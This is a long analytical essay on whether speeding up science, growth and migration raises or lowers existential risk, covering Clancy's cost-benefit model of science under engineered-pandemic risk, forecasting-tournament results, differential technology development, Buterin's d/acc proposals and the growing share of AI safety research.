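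The Global Health Security Index ranks 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics. In its first edition, in 2019, the average score was 40.2 out of 100. High-income countries averaged 51.9, which implies about 35 for the rest. In the 2021 edition, the world average was 38.9 and no country scored above 76. In that edition, 94 percent of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research, which is consistent with the laboratory scores. Richer countries are better prepared on this measure, but by less than the difference in incomes would suggest.

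The index ranked the United States first, but the country soon had one of the higher Covid-19 death rates among rich countries. Enoch Abbey and colleagues compared the index with early results in OECD countries and concluded that it did not predict how well those countries responded. Other critics objected that its questions and weights reflected the priorities of rich countries. A later study by Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for unreported deaths and for the older populations of rich countries, since older people are more likely to die of Covid-19. After these corrections, countries with higher scores did have fewer excess deaths, though the United States remained an exception. The index probably measures something real about capacity, but not whether a government will use that capacity.

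Poorer countries can build much of the most important protective capacity without waiting for general economic growth. When a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos in July 2014, Nigeria stopped the outbreak after 20 cases and eight deaths. Its health workers traced contacts through an emergency centre that foreign donors had helped set up to eradicate polio. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus before any rich country did. Years of work on HIV had left the region with strong laboratories. In both cases, work on a specific disease left countries better protected than one would expect from their incomes.

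Still, none of this comes close to protecting against extinction. An engineered disease might appear first in a large, well-connected city, and a clinic in a remote district would then help little. The benefit is largest for natural outbreaks and for accidents near new laboratories. If growth pays for both a BSL-4 laboratory and a surveillance network in a country, its neighbours may end up safer or less safe depending on which comes first. So far, governments have tended to announce new laboratories before the rules for running them.

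### Health aid, growth policy and migration

Collier estimates that $100 million given to GiveWell's best charities would save about 33,000 people, or about one in 21,000 of the population of the low-income countries. If those people did as much research as their compatriots do on average, they would raise world research by about a hundred-thousandth of 1 percent, which would bring technology forward by little more than a minute. Christiano may be right that poverty relief speeds up progress, but on these numbers a donor can be fairly confident that the speed-up is too small to be a reason for or against giving to these charities.

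Health aid may not raise income per person much. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson found in 2007 that the large improvements in life expectancy after 1940 increased populations without a clear rise in income per head. If they are right, health aid mainly prevents early deaths, as donors intend, and its effect on long-run risk is close to neutral, apart from the disease surveillance that some programmes leave behind. Nigeria's polio centre suggests that donors who want both to save lives and to reduce long-run risk could favour programmes that build surveillance capacity, without saving many fewer lives.

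Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead argued in *Growth and the case against randomista development*, a 2020 forum post, that donors should take research and advocacy for growth in poor and middle-income countries more seriously. They criticised the habit of funding only programmes that economists can test in randomised trials, such as bednets and deworming. Countries that began to grow quickly, they argued, had escaped poverty on a scale that no such programme could match. They believed that about four person-years of research would find opportunities substantially better than GiveWell's top charities. They also denied that improving health is the best way to increase growth.

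They made this claim about the welfare of people now alive. It may be true, but it leaves open how growth affects existential risk, because the successes that best support it also had the largest effects on technology. China's growth lifted almost 800 million people out of extreme poverty in forty years, by the World Bank's count. It also created the world's second major centre of AI research. A donor who had caused that growth would have done more for human welfare than all of GiveWell's charities together, and would also have changed the arms race that worries Tomasik.

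The choice of country therefore matters to anyone who accepts Hillebrandt and Halstead's argument but worries about fast technology. In the rough calculation above, a decade of extra growth speeds up world research about nine times as much in India as in all the low-income countries together. India has about twice as many people as those countries, so the effect per person who becomes richer is four or five times as large. The poorest also gain most from each extra dollar, so growth in Malawi or Niger is better on both counts than growth in a large middle-income country. The weakest part of the case is the assumption that donors know how to produce this growth, because advocacy has to persuade governments and most attempts to start a growth boom from outside have failed.

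The ability to pay for more protection is a weak reason to prioritize growth in poor countries. Small economies would still have little reason to pay, since most of the benefit would go to other countries. Ten percent more income in the low-income countries adds about 0.05 percent to the resources from which the world could pay for safety, which is as negligible as the effect on dangerous research. The better reasons are harder to measure, such as fewer civil wars and more governments able to enforce their own rules. The evidence for a link between income and democracy is weaker than it first appears.

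Migration can bring a scientist to the research frontier before the scientist's own country reaches it. Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé followed people who had competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those from low-income countries later published 34 percent fewer mathematics papers than equally talented competitors from high-income countries, and received 56 percent fewer citations. Much of the talent in poor countries apparently never goes into research.

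UNESCO counted almost 9 million researchers worldwide in 2018. A visa programme that turned 10,000 people who would otherwise have done other work into researchers would add about 0.1 percent, probably within a few years. That is more than the whole decade of extra growth in the low-income countries would add. If the newcomers chose their fields as existing researchers do, the programme would speed up research slightly in all fields, with the same uncertain effects as any other small, broad acceleration. A programme that gave places to people who work on vaccines or AI safety could do better. Most migrants aren't scientists, though. A nurse or a builder who moves from a poor country to a rich one can earn several times as much and send money home, with hardly any effect on the pace of invention.

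## What expert forecasts imply about faster science

Many funders try to speed up science as a whole, and a visa programme that adds a few thousand scientists across all fields does this on a small scale. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023), then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to work out whether funders should do this. He compared the income and health that science brings with one danger, that advances in biology will let small groups engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. He left out the risks of AI because AI companies do most of their research outside the academic institutions that such funders support. He revised his figures in May 2024.

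### A year without science

Clancy imagines that the world stops all scientific research for one year and then resumes. People later are slightly poorer and less healthy than they would have been, but the dangerous capabilities also arrive a year later. He illustrates the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. The child is born just as engineered viruses become possible, and from then on everyone has an extra chance d each year of dying from one.

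If the year of research goes ahead, the child spends one more year exposed to that danger. A child who dies will never have children, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The benefits take so long to arrive that only the grandchild enjoys them. If they make the grandchild's life better by a share x through income and a share y through health, the research is worth doing when

2d < x + y.

Clancy estimates that science and technology together raise incomes by about 1 percent a year, and that a one-year halt to science would permanently lower incomes by a quarter of that, or 0.25 percent. He values income by its logarithm and gives a healthy year of life a value of 2, so x is 0.125 percent. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years annually. He credits science with 56 percent of that rise, which makes y about 0.26 percent. The break-even value of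 d is therefore about 0.19 percent a year.

His full model adds up everyone's well-being, and two of its assumptions favour a pause. The first is that the benefits arrive 74 years after the research, because a discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. The second is that the danger begins in 15 years, and an engineered virus could spread worldwide in weeks.

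The other assumption is a discount rate of 2 percent a year. Clancy discounts the future because he assumes a 2 percent chance each year that something, most probably AI that transforms the economy, will make past trends useless as a guide, not because he thinks future people matter less. A benefit 74 years away then counts for only 22 percent of its full value.

Even so, the benefits are large. In the version he prefers, if there were no new danger, a dollar spent on science would do 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000. A year of worldwide spending on science would then add benefits equal to about 3 percent of the whole world's well-being in a year. In this version, science is still worthwhile unless it raises everyone's yearly chance of dying by more than 0.13 percentage points, which would mean over ten million extra deaths a year.

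### The 2022 tournament

To estimate the danger, Clancy relied on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 80 experts took part. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity. Participants first forecast alone, then debated within their own group and then with the other group, revising their answers as they went. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for predicting what other participants would say.

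| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| The same by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| The same by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 0.85% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Implied rise in everyone's yearly chance of death | 0.0021 points | 0.0385 points |
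| Implied yearly chance of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |

The last two rows are Clancy's conversions, which assume that the danger jumps in about 2037 or 2038 and that nobody could engineer an extinction before then. He calls the evidence for such a jump weak because the differences between periods are small compared with the spread of opinion.

### Where the answer changes sign

Under both sets of forecasts, the benefits of science still outweigh the harm from ordinary deaths. The experts' forecast for these deaths is less than a third of the break-even level, and the superforecasters' is about a sixtieth. The return on a dollar falls from 69 to 48 with the experts' forecast and to 68 with the superforecasters'.

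Extinction matters more because it would also destroy everything that might come after the period in which past trends hold. Let B be the benefit of a year of science, e the yearly chance of extinction, and V the value of that later future, with B and V both measured in years of the world's present well-being. Speeding up science is then worthwhile roughly when

B > e × V.

With the superforecasters' figures, B is about 0.03 and e is 0.0000016, so the condition holds as long as the future is worth less than about 19,000 years. With the experts' figures, B is about 0.021 and e is 0.00023, and the limit drops to 95 years. A simpler model of health raises the limits to about 91,000 and 470 years. If the experts are right, anyone who expects civilisation to last a few more centuries should therefore want to slow science down.

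Based on the superforecasters' estimates, faster science is still beneficial on balance for a person who expects something like today's world to last a few thousand years. But Beckstead put humanity's expected future at 10 billion years or more, and at that value an extinction risk of three in a trillion a year would justify pausing science. No forecaster can distinguish a risk that small from zero. For someone who shares Beckstead's view, the value of faster science depends on whether it raises or lowers the risk of extinction at all.

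In the main model, Clancy assumes that faster science raises the risk. It makes the danger start sooner, but the danger ends only when AI or something else transforms the world, and academic research doesn't affect when that happens. If science also supplied the remedy, Karnofsky's argument would apply. An extra year's worth of scientific progress would then add no exposure to the danger, and a lasting acceleration would shorten the dangerous period.

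This more hopeful picture has some support. On his reading of the experts' forecasts, the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic falls from 0.41 percent before 2050 to 0.13 percent afterwards. Both groups also thought a pandemic that humanity survives was far more likely than extinction, so researchers would probably get a warning. Researchers responded quickly to Covid-19, which was the subject of about one in twenty papers published after May 2020.

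Research might instead make the dangerous period safer without ending it. If the period has a 2 percent chance of ending each year, it lasts 50 years on average, so starting it a year early adds about 2 percent to the time people are exposed to its risks. To offset that, the extra research would have to cut the yearly risk by about 2 percent. By comparison, Clancy estimates that a year of science reduces ordinary mortality by only about 0.26 percent.

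An appendix to his report contains a different argument, that faster science favours defence because governments and large companies can afford new techniques years before small groups can. If the stock of techniques grows by a fraction g each year and small groups lag by T years, large organisations have (1 + g)^T times as many techniques to choose from as small groups do. With a 20-year lag, that is 1.5 times at 2 percent growth and 2.2 times at 4 percent. The advantage shrinks if AI shortens the lag, and an attacker may need only one technique that defenders can't counter.

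### Which group to believe

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reported that the two groups mostly didn't converge, though the organisers had hoped they would. On extinction by an engineered pathogen, the experts' median stayed at 1 percent over the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. The superforecasters' first figure would have put the limit on V at about 1,900 years instead of 19,000. The participants never debated the engineered-pathogen question directly, because the organisers feared spreading dangerous information and asked it only in a separate survey.

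Clancy gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. One of his reasons is that participants who predicted other people's answers well tended to expect less danger. Among experts, the fifth who did this best put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1 percent, while the fifth who did it worst put it at 32 percent. But someone who predicts colleagues' answers well may still share their mistakes.

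His second reason is better. The third of participants most worried about AI gave natural disasters, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, a 0.14 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01 percent. AI has nothing to do with asteroids, so some people seem to be pessimistic in general, and they may be more likely to study catastrophes.

He also cites a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, in which experts estimated the chances that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The middle of their estimates implied 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one took place. This is weak evidence, because if 2.75 had been the right expectation and the attacks were independent, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of one attack or none.

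*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, experts had given the actual outcome a 25 percent chance and superforecasters 7.2 percent. Underestimating AI matters for biological risk because AI may give attackers skills they lack.

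On the other hand, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work better than biosecurity and virology experts did. Forecasts of biological risk also moved much closer together once participants had seen the trial's results and one another's answers. A relevant experiment may resolve more disagreement than months of argument. On this evidence, odds nearer to even seem easier to defend than three to one, and no resolved question tests a forecast of extinction.

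### Forecasts that take account of AI

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3 percent. This rose to 1.5 percent if language models reached several levels of skill, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The median expert had not expected a model to match such a team before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in tests in the spring of 2025. With mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong protections against misuse of AI models, the 1.5 percent estimate fell to 0.4 percent.

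*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to estimate the danger from lone attackers. If AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15 to 1 percent, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year.

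These numbers are alarming for public health but too small to change the result of the calculation for ordinary deaths. The superforecasters' figure in the tournament already implies about 170,000 extra deaths a year. A rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent would reach Clancy's break-even level only if the average epidemic killed almost 900 million people. The new forecasts also provide little evidence about extinction, since an epidemic of 100,000 deaths is 1/800 the size of the smallest one in the tournament's questions. If extinction risk also rose fivefold, the superforecasters' limit on V would fall to about 3,800 years, but nobody has shown that the two risks rise together. Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 because of the laboratory trial, but it tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

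The added danger in these forecasts comes from AI, not from new biology. If the necessary biology is already published and AI only makes it usable, pausing science would not delay the danger. Clancy calls this being too late, and finds that faster science is then beneficial however great the danger. The newer forecasts therefore strengthen the case for safeguards and weaken the case for slowing biology. They are less reassuring about broad acceleration, which would also speed up AI.

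### Discounting the future

Clancy posted a summary, *Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks*, and some readers objected to its constant discount rate. Even at half a percent a year, a person living 10,000 years from now counts for less than a billion-billionth as much as a person today. Defenders replied that discounting reflects our ignorance about the distant future, since nobody 10,000 years ago could have known how to protect today's world. One critic answered that extinction is an exception, because people can be fairly sure how it would affect the distant future.

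That answer is convincing, because ignorance is a good reason to discount the benefits of research many decades ahead but a poor reason to discount the loss if nobody is left. Clancy does let readers choose their own value for V, though. If population stays constant and incomes grow by 1 percent a year, the future is worth about 62 years of present well-being at a discount rate of 2 percent, and about 150 years at a rate of 1 percent. The experts' limit is 95, so under their forecasts the world should want more science at the 2 percent rate but not at the 1 percent rate.

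The case for faster science still fails if we ignore future generations. The danger is 15 years away, so it threatens many people alive today, while the benefits are 74 years away and would go mostly to people not yet born.

### Speeding up science and changing what it studies

Clancy thinks faster science could be bad on balance only if the experts are right (25 percent), it is not too late for the pace of biology to matter (50 percent), and science can't speed up the remedy (50 percent). Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 6 percent chance that all three hold. He acknowledges that a large enough loss in those cases could outweigh the gains in all the others, but he doesn't calculate whether it would because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. Counting only the harmful cases, the limit on V would be about 2,000 years, and many people would say the future exceeds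 that.

Clancy recommends that funders treat speeding up science and reducing its dangers as two separate aims, with somewhat more weight on speed and little attention to how the aims interact. He makes exceptions for unusually risky fields such as gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities. He compares this approach to climate policy, where a government can cut taxes to encourage growth and subsidise clean energy at the same time. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that attempts to separate them would probably fail within a decade. Clancy replies that a few years of separation could be valuable if transformative AI is near.

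The weight each aim deserves depends on the same disputed forecasts. Suppose the future is worth 1,000 years of present well-being, and a safety programme could cut the yearly extinction risk by a tenth for the 50 years that the danger lasts on average. The programme would then be worth about a quarter as much as the income and health gains from a year of all the world's science on the superforecasters' figures, and about 50 times as much on the experts' figures.

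## Whether research can be steered toward protection

Clancy's advice to treat faster science and safer science as separate aims is useful only if funders and governments can change what researchers work on. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg traces the idea of steering research toward protection to the Mohists of ancient China, who spread knowledge of how to defend besieged cities, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical. Economists have studied how inventors and scientists respond to prices, markets and grants, mostly in energy and medicine.

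### Risky technologies and three ways to counter them

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns Bostrom's concept into the principle that governments, research funders and companies should delay or halt technologies that increase risk, and advance those that reduce it or can replace a risky technology. It cites climate policy as a precedent, since that has brought forward low-emission technologies. Most of the examples below come from Sandberg, a co-author of the paper.

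| Category | Effect | Biological example | Other example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Creates or worsens a danger | Experiments that make a virus spread more easily | Quantum computers that can break today's encryption |
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology itself | Microbes with an altered genetic code, so that they can't pass genes to wild ones | Code locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Limits the harm without modifying the risky technology | A vaccine against a whole class of viruses | Encryption that quantum computers can't break |
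| Substitute | Gives the same benefit with less danger | Animal vaccines that don't need a contagious virus to carry them | Solar power in place of coal |

The biological substitute is for a proposed method of vaccinating wild animals, in which a virus spreads the vaccine from one animal to the next. The method would be cheap, but the same techniques might help someone design a harmful virus.

A safety technology needs the cooperation of whoever runs the risky one. The United States began fitting code locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them. Sandberg reports that installation lagged for years and that officers may have set the codes to a row of zeros. A defensive technology can work without such cooperation, and so can a substitute if it is cheap and good enough, though the substitute may bring its own dangers. *The low‐carbon risk society*, a review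 of energy research, describes 12 risk trade-offs each for solar energy, electric vehicles and energy-saving retrofits.

The principle requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible. In the first version of *Differential technology development*, they also argued that the approach could still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the principle but keeps both requirements.

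### Buterin's defence-first version

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a different programme in a 2023 essay and revised it in *d/acc* (2025), short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to build tools that help defenders more than attackers, in biology, physical security, computing and public information. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, he wrote the 2023 essay in response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and to the growth of effective accelerationism, a movement that favours faster technological progress.

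Sandbrink and colleagues would accept any technology that reduces risk. Buterin rejects protections, such as constant surveillance, that give a central authority more power, because the authority may itself be the source of danger. He points out that government-funded research may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic. He also distrusts slowing technology down, arguing that growth has done people enormous good and that whoever finds a deniable way to cheat on a slowdown will get ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in some cases, including nuclear non-proliferation so far, but not that it can work forever.

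To illustrate success, he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and pocket devices detect the new virus in a breath. The outbreak dies out because 60 percent of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay at home when they test positive. Assuming those people infect nobody and the rest behave as before, it would die out only if filtering had already cut the number of people each case infects to below 2.5.

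AI safety researchers raised the objection Buterin found most compelling, that defence would come too late if superintelligence was only a few years away. In 2025 he therefore added two ways to slow dangerous technology. The milder one is legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI, and perhaps for owners of equipment that an AI hacks to do harm, which would give those owners a reason to secure it. The stronger one is a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week, and the bodies could only approve all the chips or none, so no army could get an exemption. He considers both measures stopgaps, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what needs a supercomputer now. The revision brings his position much closer to that of Sandbrink and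 colleagues.

### Why an early push can last

Models of directed technical change assume that inventors choose the fields with the highest rewards. An invention that saves energy earns more when energy is expensive, and an improvement to a widely used technology has more potential buyers. Researchers in an advanced field can also build on more earlier work. Governments can raise the reward in a field with a subsidy or lower it with a tax.

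Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, used such a model to study an economy that can produce goods with clean or dirty inputs. Stripped down, the comparison that an inventor makes is

reward for clean research / reward for dirty research = s × (C / D)^m,

where C and D are the levels of clean and dirty technology and s is the effect of policy, equal to 1 if there is none. The power m is positive if users can easily replace one input with the other. In that case, the more advanced technology attracts more research and pulls further ahead.

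Suppose that m is 1 and clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology. Inventors prefer dirty research until a policy more than doubles the relative reward for clean research. If they then switch, and clean technology improves by 5 percent a year while dirty technology stands still, clean technology catches up after about 14 years. The policy can then end, because clean research pays better without help. If the government waits ten years while dirty technology improves by 5 percent a year, the policy must at first more than triple the relative reward, and it must last about 24 years. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues found that temporary measures can be enough and that delay is costly. The best policy in their model combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, because a tax alone would have to be excessively high.

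Falling costs can have a similar effect. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels has dropped by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, cut the price to about a tenth. Early buyers who paid a high price therefore made panels cheaper for later buyers.

The result about temporary policy depends on the two technologies competing as substitutes. A universal vaccine doesn't compete for customers with experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and progress on the vaccine doesn't make those experiments less rewarding. Funders may therefore have to keep paying for defensive work, whereas a successful substitute eventually no longer needs subsidies.

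### Evidence from patents, trials and grants

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), David Popp compared American patents for energy technologies with energy prices over a period that included the oil shocks of the 1970s. He found two effects that match the theory. Inventors patented more when energy was more expensive, and they patented more in fields with a better stock of earlier knowledge, which he judged by how often later patents cited earlier ones.

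Car makers provide a sharper test because one company can work on both clean and dirty engines. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues followed companies' patents across 80 countries over several decades. They counted electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and internal combustion engines as dirty. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean patents and fewer dirty ones. The fall in dirty patents means that the tax changed the direction of research instead of merely adding to it. Companies also tended to continue with whichever kind of research they and others had done before. This would help a clean industry once it was established, but it initially works against the change.

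Amy Finkelstein (2004) studied what happened when US policies made existing vaccines more profitable. Officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, Medicare began to pay for flu vaccination, and a compensation fund protected the makers of some childhood vaccines from lawsuits. Companies started many more clinical trials of new vaccines against these diseases, relative to similar diseases that the policies didn't affect. But she found no comparable rise in earlier stages of research. The policies apparently led companies to test ideas they already had. A promise of sales may therefore do little against a danger that nobody yet knows how to counter, unless there is also money for basic research.

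Scientists who depend on grants are harder to redirect. *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), by Kyle Myers, examined how biomedical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for specified topics. Scientists needed a substantial amount of expected funding to change topic even slightly. Myers also found that these calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra cost. Suppose $500,000 supports a scientist's usual work, but bringing the same scientist into a protective field takes $1 million. A budget of $100 million then funds 100 projects instead of 200, and the programme breaks even only if each newcomer achieves twice as much as the average grant holder. New doctoral students have no established topic to give up, so they may be cheaper to recruit, but they take years to train.

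### What existential risks lack

The energy and vaccine studies involve products with paying customers, which protection against a rare catastrophe often lacks. Suppose a vaccine against an engineered virus costs $1 billion to develop, has a 0.5 percent chance of being needed each year, and would earn its maker $10 billion if needed. The expected revenue over ten years is about $490 million, so no company would develop it. Yet if the vaccine would prevent $5 trillion in losses from an outbreak, the expected saving over the same period is more than $240 billion. A government could promise to buy the vaccine in advance, but it would have to choose the right virus.

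Buterin faces the same problem because anyone can copy an openly published design. He wants better ways to fund such work and admits that earlier schemes turned into popularity contests. In his latest proposal, jurors say which of two projects contributed more to a given result, and competing AI models extend the jurors' answers to thousands of other projects. Comparing two projects may be easier than judging what one is worth to humanity, but the jurors still need a way to tell which project made people safer.

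Steering research toward protection is difficult because feedback is slow or absent. A car company soon learns whether a battery works and sells, whereas successful protection against a disaster leaves nothing to observe. Funders can partly avoid this problem by choosing protection that also works against ordinary harms. For example, researchers can test air filters against seasonal flu, and hospitals and schools have a reason to buy them now. But buyers will reward whatever works best against flu, which may be useless against a pathogen designed to evade it.

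Climate change and hepatitis B were also known harms before governments acted on them. Quick feedback matters less when people understand a future danger precisely, but few existential risks are as well defined as the threat quantum computers pose to encryption. Mathematicians developed replacements for ordinary encryption before anyone had built a quantum computer able to break it. They already knew which codes such a computer would break and how, and banks and governments had secrets worth paying to protect.

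### Telling protection from danger

Experts can misjudge even a finished piece of research. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar. As Sandberg recounts, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later translated it and used it to design stealth aircraft. Nielsen gives examples of technologies that are hard to classify as protective or dangerous even when the facts are clear. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack threatens mass killing, but its purpose is to deter such an attack. A vaccine protects people, but an army could vaccinate its own soldiers and then release the disease.

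Sandberg replies that some dangers can be foreseen from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Forecasts are also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators repeat such judgements regularly.

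A funder must choose well more often when its mistakes do more harm. If a good choice reduces risk by one unit and a bad choice raises it by one, the funder must be right more than half the time to reduce risk on average. If a bad choice does ten times as much harm, it must be right more than about 91 percent of the time. That favours modest projects with direct effects, such as better ventilation, over powerful general-purpose technologies.

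### Inventions that arrive anyway

Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" is that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless research effectively stops. Many failed bans seem to support it. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption but failed because code was too easy to copy and send abroad. Other bans have held, such as the international protocol against blinding laser weapons. It came into force in 1998, before any army had used the weapons in battle, and governments have shown little interest in them since.

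Sandberg concludes that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of partial measures, and compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though a determined burglar can get in. He suggests that public opposition to nuclear power held back some kinds of reactor without a ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

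Steering can also succeed if the conjecture is true, because the order of inventions still matters. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas. If a danger is due in 15 years and its remedy in 20, an imperfect ban that delays the danger by six years would put the remedy first.

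### Rivals who don't hold back

The history of biological weapons supports Buterin's worry about cheating. The United States renounced them in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then secretly expanded its own programme. But the United States could still work on vaccines and detection, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country risks less by giving up a weapon if it can defend itself in other ways.

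In a version of Acemoglu and colleagues' model with two groups of countries, environmental regulation in the richer group alone may avert a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs are interchangeable enough. Poorer countries can then copy the clean technology the richer ones develop. This works for energy because everyone wants electricity and few people care how a power station makes it. But a government that wants a weapon wants its capacity to do harm, so it won't accept a harmless substitute.

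Penalties could help if someone could impose them on every competitor. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* models a race in which developers can gain speed by ignoring safety. Even penalties that are not very efficient generally reduce unsafe behaviour by slowing unsafe developers, but highly efficient ones can suppress useful innovation when the risk is low. Between countries, the harder problem is usually that nobody has the authority to impose penalties.

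A protective project can go ahead with the support of one funder, whereas a ban fails if even one developer ignores it. If each of ten funders has only a 20 percent chance of recognising a good project, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent. Having many funders also raises the chance that at least one will support a dangerous project that looks protective, which makes it more important that they share what they know about risks.

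### Protection that invites risk

People may respond to protection by taking more risks. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced total road deaths, because drivers who felt safer drove less carefully and put pedestrians in more danger. Later evidence has mostly favored the rules. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for example, found in 2003 that seat-belt laws saved lives, and found no significant evidence that people who wore belts drove more dangerously.

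If protection removes a share r of the danger from each risky act, total danger still falls as long as the number of acts rises by less than r / (1 − r). When protection halves the danger, the number of acts would have to double to cancel the benefit. When it removes only a fifth, a 25 percent rise is enough. Drivers wearing seat belts may not respond that strongly, since a crash can still injure them. A laboratory that gains prestige from risky experiments, while the rest of the world bears most of the danger, has less reason to hold back. A partly effective universal vaccine could make regulators more willing to approve experiments on the viruses it covers, so its funder would also need to track how many experiments follow.

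## AI safety research against AI capability research

Muehlhauser and Salamon proposed differential intellectual progress with AI in mind. In 2012 hardly anyone worked on AI safety, so there was little to measure. Safety and capability research have both grown enormously since then, and AI systems now do part of the work in each.

### How much AI research is about safety

The share of AI research that concerns safety depends heavily on how broadly one defines safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory used a broad definition that included ethics, and only about 2 percent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 met it, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024).

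A narrower definition of safety research covers misalignment and the dangers of the most advanced systems, but not fairness, ethics or ordinary reliability. For the table, a language model applied this definition to the titles and abstracts of papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS).

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
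| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% |

The number of other papers for every safety paper fell from about 300 in 2019 to 11 in 2026. In Dai's 2013 example, safety work could finish in time only if its proportion to other work changed, and by this measure it has. Yudkowsky had expected the change to come from the rationality and effective altruism movement, but only about 16 percent of the 2026 safety papers had an identifiable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with five of the nine safety papers in 2019.

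Staff numbers have also risen. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical work, and the other 500 did policy and other non-technical work. His count leaves out many people who don't call their work AI safety. The increase also doesn't show that safety's share of the AI workforce rose, because companies were hiring capability researchers quickly over the same years.

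Spending is the hardest to measure. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, offered $40 million for technical safety research. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024, more than a hundred times as much. This comparison omits what companies spend on their own safety teams, which they seldom publish.

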